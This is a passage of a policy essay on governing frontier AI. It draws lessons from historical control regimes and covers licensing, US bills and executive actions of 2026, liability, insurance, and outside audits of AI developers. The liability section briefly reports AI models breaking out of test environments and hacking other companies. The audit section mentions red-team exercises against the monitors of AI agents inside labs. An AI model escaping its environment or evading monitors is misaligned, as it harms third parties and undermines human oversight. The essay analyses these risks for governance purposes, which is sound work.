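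Better detection did not guarantee an effective response. In 1992, IAEA samples showed that North Korea had understated how much plutonium it had separated. North Korea refused a special inspection and, despite years of threats and deals, conducted its first nuclear test in 2006.

The NPT is now under unusual strain. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the treaty's five-yearly review conference ended without agreement in May 2026, for the third time in a row. The United States insisted on criticising Iran in the final document, while Iran objected that the draft no longer condemned US and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under IAEA inspection. The conference's president called the outcome "disastrous for this regime". The treaty's obligations still apply, and no other member has followed North Korea in leaving. But a government that sees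 inspected sites bombed may conclude that accepting inspections does little to protect it.

### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the clearest success of the six. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Every country has joined, and together they have phased out about 99% of the listed chemicals. Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover by about 2066.

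The first version of the Montreal Protocol asked rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by 1998, but its drafters made it easy to tighten. A two-thirds majority can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical, and the decision binds every member without another round of ratification. By 1992 the members had agreed on a complete phase-out in rich countries by 1996. It also helped that a few large companies made most CFCs, with DuPont alone accounting for about a quarter of world production, and that substitutes were available at tolerable prices. A fund paid poorer countries to switch, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

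The main test of enforcement came after 2010, when production of one of these chemicals, CFC-11, was supposed to have ended worldwide. Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues noticed that the gas was disappearing from the air too slowly, and in May 2018 they reported that emissions had risen by about 25% since 2012. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam makers, and 18 admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternative. In 2019 scientists used readings from South Korea and Japan to trace 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly two provinces. China's government cracked down, and global emissions were back to their earlier level by 2019.

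The detection was impressive, but nobody reported the violation for about five years. Detection also depended on luck, because CFC-11 stays in the air for decades and spreads around the world, and scientists were already measuring it for other reasons.

### What AI shares with these cases

Five features seem to have helped these regimes last, although no regime had all of them in full.

| Regime | Physical things to inspect | Few suppliers | Affordable substitutes | Outsiders can detect failures | Ease of changing the rules |
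|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Products and factories | No | Sometimes | Partly, through reports of side effects | Fairly easy |
| Aircraft | Aircraft and parts | Yes | No | Yes, crashes are public | Fairly easy |
| Reactors | Plants and fuel | Yes | Yes | Partly | Fairly easy |
| Company accounts | Very little | Yes | No | Often only after a collapse | Moderate |
| Nuclear weapons | Uranium and plutonium | Yes | Partly, through alliances | Often | Very hard |
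| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Chemicals and factories | Yes | Yes | Yes, from air samples | Easy for listed chemicals |
| Frontier AI | Chips and data centres, but not copied weights | Yes for chips, less so for models | No | Rarely | Depends on the law |

AI is easiest to control through its physical inputs and suppliers. Only a few companies can make the chips for training a frontier model, and the buildings that house them are visible by satellite. But this advantage is shrinking faster than it did for nuclear weapons. The amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb has fallen perhaps by a factor of a few since 1945, while the compute needed for a given AI capability falls by at least that much every year or two. Once someone has copied a model's weights, inspectors have very little to look for.

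The lack of a good substitute is the greatest weakness of controls on AI. Refrigerator makers could give up CFCs and still sell refrigerators, but a company or army that gives up the most capable AI model has to accept a worse one, and its rivals may not give theirs up.

Independent detection is nearly as weak. A secret training run uses a lot of electricity, but air sampling can't show what the chips are computing the way it can show CFC emissions, and a model deployed internally can misbehave without anyone outside the company knowing. In this respect AI is more like company accounts than CFCs, so the PCAOB's difficulties are probably a better guide than the Montreal Protocol's success.

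Most of these regimes also improved after failures. The FDA gained its powers after people died, the IAEA improved its methods after missing Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, and Congress tightened aircraft certification after two crashes. Those failures were terrible, but people could still fix the rules afterwards. If a failure of AI control could be irreversible, regulators would have to learn from near misses and deliberate tests instead.

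### How far the record can be trusted

These six cases are a biased sample, because people mostly study regimes that survived or collapsed dramatically. A fair sample would include more cases like the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships until it lapsed in 1936 after Japan pulled out; the 1987 US–Soviet ban on intermediate-range missiles, which ended in 2019; and New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, which expired in February 2026. It would also include controls that officials quietly stopped enforcing and that no historian has written about.

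Even taken at face value, the record supports only modest claims. The six regimes have run for about 410 years in total without anyone abolishing one, counting from 1906 for medicines, 1926 for aircraft, 1954 for reactors, 2002 for the PCAOB, 1970 for the NPT and 1989 for the Montreal Protocol. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, the yearly risk of abolition could be as high as 0.7%. At that rate, a regime would have slightly less than an even chance of lasting a century. The true risk may well be higher, since these regimes are on the list partly because they survived.

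None of the six cases spans much more than a century. The best-known older example is Tokugawa Japan, which restricted firearms from the 17th century to the 19th. Historians disagree about how strict the restrictions were, and for most of that time Japan kept out nearly all foreigners and faced little military competition.

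## What would licensing achieve, and at what cost?

Licensing requires a company to get an authority's permission before it starts or continues an activity. Without licensing, the company can usually go ahead until somebody shows that its product is dangerous, which is too late if it has already done something irreversible, such as publishing a model's weights. US medicines have needed such permission since 1962. The most advanced US AI models have in effect needed it since the summer of 2026, although Congress has passed no law requiring it.

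### How a licence would work

A legislature first has to decide what needs a licence.

| Licence for | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each model | Testers can look for specific dangerous abilities | Developers change their models constantly |
| The company | Covers research, security and internal deployment | Misses a small company with a dangerous model |
| The data centre | Large sites are hard to hide | The owner may not know what customers are training |

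A country can combine these. Aviation regulators certify each aircraft design and also license the airlines.

The next choice is when to require a license. Requiring one before training could prevent a dangerous model from being built, but the regulator would have to guess what the model would be able to do. If the license is required before internal deployment, the regulator can test the finished model. Waiting until release provides even better evidence, but by then the company may have used the model for months, and someone may have stolen the weights.

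The applicant then has to supply evidence, which would probably include tests for dangerous abilities, an account of safeguards and security, and an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The law also has to define "acceptable". Under the original version of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, a model's anticipated benefits would have to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of both. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

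That definition is more permissive than it sounds. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $200 billion and a 10% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $100 billion, which is less than the expected benefits, so on a simple reading the model passes. A legislature that doesn't want to accept such risks would need to set a maximum probability of disaster that applies whatever the benefits.

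Someone also has to judge the evidence. A government agency can do its own testing, or it can license private organisations to do it, as the July bill proposed. Under the bill, the responsible official would have to revoke a verifier's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. The second ground would not apply if the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. These rules would give verifiers a reason to be strict and to keep up with the technology.

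Finally, the authority needs a way to suspend a licence. Suspension can stop a model that runs on the developer's servers within hours, provided the developer can still shut it down. A bipartisan bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep that ability, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). But suspending the licence of an open-weight model does little, because existing copies keep working. Permission to publish weights is effectively permanent, so it should require stronger evidence than permission to run a hosted service.

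Companies also need a way to appeal. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft under which a company could challenge a blocked release in federal court. Under any such law, it matters whether the block stays in force during the case. If it does not, a developer could release a model simply by suing, and the government would gain little by winning later.

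### Licensing companies instead of models

As algorithms improve, a fixed compute threshold misses a growing number of capable models. To address this, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the companies that do the most advanced work, rather than individual models, in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. The rules might apply to a company once its yearly spending on AI research and development passes a certain level.

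Licensing large AI companies rather than individual models has several advantages. The rules would apply to OpenAI however little compute it used to train a model such as GPT-5. Duties on a company can also cover its security, its research and the models it never releases. A university group that trains one efficient model would not have to hire compliance staff.

The original U.S. House of Representatives bill combines the two approaches. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Their duties depend on their revenue and AI development spending over the previous three years. Developers with revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. The licensed verifiers assess only developers with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at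 least $10 billion.

Two details of these thresholds could cause problems. The main duties apply only to developers that pass both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so a laboratory could spend $20 billion of investors' money, sell nothing and avoid them. The responsible official must also review the thresholds at least every two years, but may only raise them. Raising the dollar thresholds makes sense because, with 3% inflation, $10 billion will be worth only about $500 million in today's money after a century. But the compute threshold will need to fall, because better algorithms will achieve the same capabilities with fewer than 10^26 operations, and only Congress could lower it.

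Licensing the largest companies gives people some control over each new capability when it first appears, and some time to prepare before others have it. It doesn't stop capabilities from spreading, which is the deeper problem. At the rates of improvement described earlier, many companies too small to need a licence could, within about five years, build what only the largest can build now.

### Licensing without a law: the United States in 2026

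The Trump administration did not set out to license AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says it first tried to win the AI race with China by removing regulation it considered burdensome. The policy changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives the sequence of events. It was published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party and strongly critical of Trump.

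On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary process for frontier models. The order stated that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos with extra safeguards ("Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5", June 2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. Under US export rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the country, so a company that cannot check every user's nationality may have to withdraw a service from everyone.

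OpenAI was the next company affected. It had planned a public launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it previewed the model to a small group of partners instead. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for broad release. In early August the administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework, but it did not publish the text.

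The government must have lifted or eased the controls on Anthropic, because the company was offering a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, by November 2026, when the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed it in "Fable and Mythos 5.2". If Anthropic accepted conditions in return, they work like licence terms that outsiders cannot read.

The White House has since added to the system. In October it unveiled a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). By December the force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

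The episode is evidence that a government can stop a frontier model within days without causing a long delay. OpenAI waited 12 days between preview and clearance, while the FDA's median drug review takes months. But outsiders do not know what evidence officials examined in that time or whether they would have refused clearance, so the quick approval may reflect an efficient review or hardly any review.

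The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been justified, but objects that the president gained control over releases without authority from Congress, published standards or clear limits. The 2018 export statute makes this worse by exempting most such decisions from the usual procedure for challenging agencies in court. A future president could also abandon the arrangement in a day, as Trump did with Biden's order, and companies would have no legal duty to continue.

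### The bills in Congress

Several bills would replace this arrangement with a statute. Hashim and colleagues compare three that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a much stricter bill.

| Bill | Who tests | Main requirement | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
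| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Government approval before release | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or external deployment | Yes, including emergency orders |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verifiers | No binding federal safety standards | Yes |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new cabinet-level agency | Pause on advanced development, then approval before deployment | Yes, and permanent ban on superintelligence |

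The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, is the closest to ordinary licensing. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had already called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas.

The SAFE AI Act goes further in what it regulates. Under it, CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limit what goes into AI development. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, and so could in effect ban fully automated AI research. No regulator of medicines or aircraft has comparable power over how fast a whole technology improves.

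The power to limit how fast AI capability grows would be difficult to use, because capability has no agreed unit and estimates of progress already differ widely. Limiting compute is easier, but it doesn't account for better algorithms. If CAISI let a company double its training compute each year while algorithms became three times as efficient, the company's effective compute would still grow sixfold a year. If algorithms became ten times as efficient each year, it would grow twentyfold.

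Another problem is that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get the power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. If efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls about fivefold in those 18 months. An agency needs time to hire staff and write standards, but Congress could still shorten the gap by making developers report their most advanced models straight away.

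*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsored by Sanders and Casar, would ban some systems altogether. It defines superintelligence to include systems that match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". That could cover systems well short of what most people mean by the word, possibly including some that exist now. The wording matters because the penalties are up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported in September that the bill faced long odds.

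None of these bills is law, and all of them lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Only the SAFE AI Act now has sponsors from both parties. The original FRONTIER Act had them too, and its aims included avoiding a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its main Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, is not formally a sponsor of the revised version, which leaves stronger state laws in place.

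### What the companies propose

OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed federal rules. OpenAI's blueprint includes evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports, outside audits and a "procurement gate", which would presumably make government purchases depend on meeting the requirements. This would give companies some reason to comply, because the government is a large customer, but a company that didn't comply could still sell to everyone else.

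Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security, a spokesperson said in New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026). In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft, which leaked in October, much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now.

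Part of that criticism depends on what one compares the draft with. The power to stop a release now rests largely on secret executive discretion, which almost any law with clear procedures would limit. But if evaluators can't block a release, a company that disagrees with their finding of a serious danger can release the model anyway and accept the bad publicity.

### Can anyone say when a model is safe enough?

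Licensing works best when the regulator knows what to measure. A drug company usually seeks approval to treat a particular disease, so a trial can compare survival or symptoms in patients with and without the drug. A frontier model has no single use, and there is no agreed outcome to measure. People can also give it new tools or instructions after approval, so the original tests may not apply to the system they end up using.

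The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint rely on methods that do not yet exist. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, similarly concludes that nobody can say when testers have done enough to call a system safe.

Even a good test has statistical limits. If testers try 3,000 representative requests and see no dangerous answers, they can be 95% confident that the rate of dangerous answers is below about 0.1%. On a service that handles a billion requests a day, that rate would still allow a million dangerous answers daily. Attackers make this worse by searching for requests that the testers missed.

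This is a serious objection to treating a licence as a certificate of safety, but a regulator can do useful work without certifying that models are safe. It can refuse to license a model that demonstrably helps novices make a biological weapon, even if it cannot prove that other models are harmless. It can have a model released in stages, starting with a few thousand users, and watch for problems. It can also check things that are easier to measure than safety, such as whether the developer protects the weights and can shut the model down.

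People disagree about who should develop the missing tests. The Washington Examiner article favours licensed private verifiers, because a market for verification would attract money and talent. An earlier federal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would instead have set up a government testing programme to give Congress data for later rules. Collecting evidence first would avoid some bad rules, but it also lets developers release models in the meantime. A law could block the clearest dangers now and add tests as they improve.

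### Delay, openness and competition

Strict approval can also do harm by delaying useful products, as slow drug reviews did. A long review might hold back a model that could speed up medical research or find software flaws before criminals do. Open-weight models trail the leading models by a few months, so if a review took longer than that, people could download an unlicensed foreign model as capable as the one awaiting approval. A licensing agency therefore has to be fast, unless other countries adopt similar rules.

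Licensing would be especially hard on open-weight developers, because they could not meet conditions that require monitoring users or withdrawing a model. A strict regime might end the open release of the most capable models in the countries that adopt it, which would hurt researchers and small companies that rely on these models.

Licensing can also protect large companies from competition, since part of the cost is the same for every applicant. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. That is 6% of the budget of a developer at the lower spending threshold in the original FRONTIER Act (equivalent to about $330 million a year), but only 0.6% for a developer at the upper threshold. Large companies may welcome rules that they can afford more easily than their rivals can.

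The usual reply is to exempt small developers, and the thresholds do that, since very few start-ups spend $1 billion in three years. But companies just below the thresholds might stay small or split their work to avoid the rules, although the bill counts affiliates together to prevent some of this. The exemption also becomes less safe as small developers gain access to dangerous capabilities. Charging fees in proportion to revenue would reduce the cost for small developers without exempting anyone from the most important tests.

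### Political favouritism

Officials who can refuse a licence could use that power for political or financial gain. The Center for American Progress suggests that an administration could secretly give its own party early access to a new model before an election, demand changes to a model's political content, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The Center presents these only as possibilities, but it cites the administration's separate dispute with Anthropic over military contracts as a reason for suspicion.

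The government exercised the power in 2026 without a licensing law, so refusing to pass one would not remove this danger. A statute could make abuse harder by requiring published standards, written reasons and a decision within a fixed time. The Center also wants court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule a restriction. None of these safeguards is secure over decades, because governments can change who runs a regulator without changing its legal powers, as happened when most of the board that oversees US company auditors was replaced.

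The risk also depends on how much power the agency has in ordinary times. An emergency order that expires after 60 days unless a court extends it gives officials less leverage than a requirement that they approve every release. But emergency orders stop fewer dangerous models, because someone has to notice the danger before officials can act.

### Would US courts allow it?

Developers could argue that licensing restricts speech. US courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which require people to get permission before publishing. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that the government could not require an export licence for publishing encryption source code. The court later withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the Constitution protects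 source code as speech.

It is unclear how far this reasoning applies to AI. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, while nobody writes a model's weights or can read them in the same way. Rules on internal deployment or on running a commercial service look more like regulation of conduct. A ban on publishing weights is the most open to challenge, and unfortunately publication is also what matters most to prevent.

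The Supreme Court's decision in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), on film censorship, indicates what a lawful licensing system might need. The censor had to act quickly, get a prompt decision from a court and carry the burden of proof. Fast court review would suit AI licensing well, but putting the burden of proof on the government would conflict with the purpose of licensing, which is to make the developer show that a model is safe. If courts treated model weights as speech, Congress might have to drop that requirement for open-weight models.

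Courts may also limit what a licensing agency can do. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of great economic and political importance. The bills would meet this requirement better than an executive order, because they explicitly let officials block models. But a law meant to last for decades needs broad wording to cover future technology, and courts may read broad wording narrowly. Congress would probably have to update the statute from time to time, despite the risk that opponents weaken it.

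### Models that never leave the company

A licence that applies only at release gives developers a reason to keep their best models private. They could use these models to write software or design new models while the public and regulators see only older ones. A stricter release test would strengthen this incentive.

In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports and other organisations asked the Senate to require more examination of models before both internal and external deployment (ARI, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would do this. The original FRONTIER Act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, but it would also require a large developer's safety framework to cover how the developer decides whether to use a model internally. Outsiders could check the framework, but the company would still make the decision.

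Developers can fairly object that they produce many experimental versions of each model, and waiting for permission to use each one would stop most research. A regulator could avoid this by requiring approval only for certain uses, such as giving a model control of important company systems or letting it direct the training of its successor. Placing government evaluators inside companies would also reduce delays, because the evaluators could test a model while developers were still working on it. But the evaluators would learn valuable trade secrets, so the government would need strict rules about where they could work afterwards.

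### Liability and insurance

Legislators can also make developers pay for the harm their models cause. This gives companies a reason to prevent accidents without requiring officials to decide in advance what counts as safe. Among other requirements, the SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) cites cases in which companies' models broke out of test environments and hacked other companies. Liability works well for this kind of harm because the victim is identifiable and a court can measure the losses.

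The Senate draft that Stan describes would instead impose a duty of care to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. If a court applied this duty like ordinary negligence law, a developer that took reasonable precautions would not have to pay, even if its model did great damage. Strict liability, under which the developer pays regardless of its precautions, is simpler for victims and gives the developer a reason to look for precautions that a court would not think of.

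Legal liability works poorly for the largest disasters because a company can't pay more than it is worth. If a company worth $50 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's expected payment is at most $500 million, a twentieth of that. Its owners have too little reason to prevent the disaster. If people lost control of AI altogether, there might also be no functioning court in which to sue.

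Compulsory insurance fills part of the gap. US nuclear operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund if the damage from an accident exceeds their cover. Together, the insurance and the fund provide about $16 billion. A similar fund for AI would also give developers a financial interest in one another's safety. But insurers set prices mainly from past claims, and there are hardly any for AI disasters. They might charge too little or exclude the worst risks. They might also refuse to offer cover, and compulsory insurance would then work like a ban.

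Liability has an advantage over decades because courts can apply general principles to technology that did not exist when a legislature wrote the law. But the company responsible may be gone by the time harm appears. Asbestos diseases often appear decades after exposure, and claims drove the manufacturer Johns-Manville into bankruptcy in 1982. Insurance can also outlast the products it covers. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began in 1866, when boiler explosions were common, made inspection part of its business, and still inspects boilers.

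## Can audits keep developers honest?

Regulators that license AI models and insurers that cover them rely mostly on what developers say about their own work. An audit lets an outsider check those claims. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out a detailed plan for such audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Some of them work at organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in audits becoming more common. By late 2026 outside evaluators were working inside two leading companies, but only because the companies had let them in.

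### What published reports leave out

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report covering the risks of using AI to speed up AI research. The company wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in that version. Its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

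The public statement sounded more reassuring than the evidence behind it, though it was not false. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models posed a low catastrophic risk at the time, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Auditors can also reject a company's reasoning. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the size and framing of a survey it relied on. And auditors can find weaknesses that the company doesn't know about. METR's *Updates* page describes two exercises in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Both times they found several new vulnerabilities.

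An audit can still mislead if it covers only one model. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company whose main product is well controlled while an internal research model has fewer safeguards and more permissions. Another company might protect its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly, so a thief could steal them and run the model without the safeguards that the auditors tested. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

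### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | Length and access | What auditors can find | What they still take on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; can query several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests; glaring gaps in safeguards | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000–$600,000 |
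| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; internal documents, some training logs, compute records, staff interviews | Carelessness; cherry-picked test results; policies that staff ignore | That the areas they sampled are typical, and that nobody is actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Years; full access to all models, compute accounts and internal messages about safety | Most concealment; large secret training runs | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
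| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

The cost estimates are very uncertain. The plan recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced.

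Audits at AAL-2 rely on substantial assumptions. Suppose a company has 50 internal systems, one of which has a serious flaw, and auditors examine ten at random. They have an 80% chance of missing the flawed system. If the flaw persists and they draw a new sample every year, they have about a one in three chance of missing it five years in a row. A dishonest company could raise those odds by steering the auditors away from it.

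In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. To rule out a secret training run, auditors have to account for all of a company's computing power, which is technically hard. They also need a way to inspect valuable models without being able to leak them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software for this on secure chips, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use. AAL-3 would also require someone other than the companies to pay for audits. AAL-4 would require hardware that can prove what it is running, and probably a government's involvement. Under the plan, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

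The plan treated unknown flaws in long-used cryptography as one of the few remaining doubts at AAL-4. That doubt looks more serious after the weaknesses AI models found in late 2026.

### How long a finding stays true

An accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks if the developer adds a tool, adjusts a filter or sends some requests to a different model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. For example, a finding that a model can't carry out cyberattacks might apply only while the model has no internet access.

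One proposal is for auditors to check different things at different intervals. They might review a company's management once or twice a year, examine each major release or incident as it happens, and use software to watch for changes to the running system.

If audits expire automatically after every important change, companies could lack a valid audit much of the time. A company that makes an important change every two weeks, and whose auditors take a week to check each one, would have a valid audit only half the time. Regulators, rather than companies, would have to decide which changes are important, because a company would have a reason to call every change minor.

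### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that train a model using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model and send summaries of the risks from using their models internally to the state. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit, although developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators. An earlier draft would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that provision.

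New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar and doesn't require an outside audit either, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, and penalties can reach $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three state laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

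Disclosure gives outsiders something to check. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies get some power to verify it. The report finds that California needs more capacity to evaluate models, fuller information about serious incidents and a plan for AI that automates AI research. California must also decide how much detail to require in safety frameworks, because if it requires too little, a company can keep its promises without doing much.

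The EU's AI Act goes further. All providers of general-purpose models must document them, and providers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls into this group unless its provider shows that it should not. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine violators up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

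The Act does not require developers to hire an auditor, but the voluntary code of practice that most large developers use to show compliance calls for independent outside evaluators. The code makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a great deal while evaluators are scarce. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but it still has to comply with the Act.

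### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. The next month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to do so with METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have workspace in Anthropic's offices, company equipment and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that they can publish and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. However, Anthropic can require redactions, and its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

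METR's first long assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, shows how these terms work in practice. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, but said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times.

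METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from rival developers. Readers therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether the findings depended on it. That right is valuable because readers would not otherwise know how much was missing.

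Some studies are redacted less heavily. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study of AI agents used inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The October study dealt with training methods and the pace of research, which competitors want to know about. As AI does more of that research, more of the evidence about risk is likely to be commercially sensitive.

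OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November, in "Our first phase of embedded assessments". It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works on an agreed set of questions and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Using four organisations makes it less likely that all of them miss the same problem. But if each has a narrow task, a problem outside all four tasks may go unexamined. The delays OpenAI can request also need a firm limit, since a warning about a model is much less useful six months after release.

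These arrangements already meet parts of AAL-2 and in some respects go beyond it. They fall short of AAL-3 because the auditors don't have the authority to examine whatever they like.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the accord as several layers of checking, from internal risk reviews to outside auditors whose reports go to the companies' boards.

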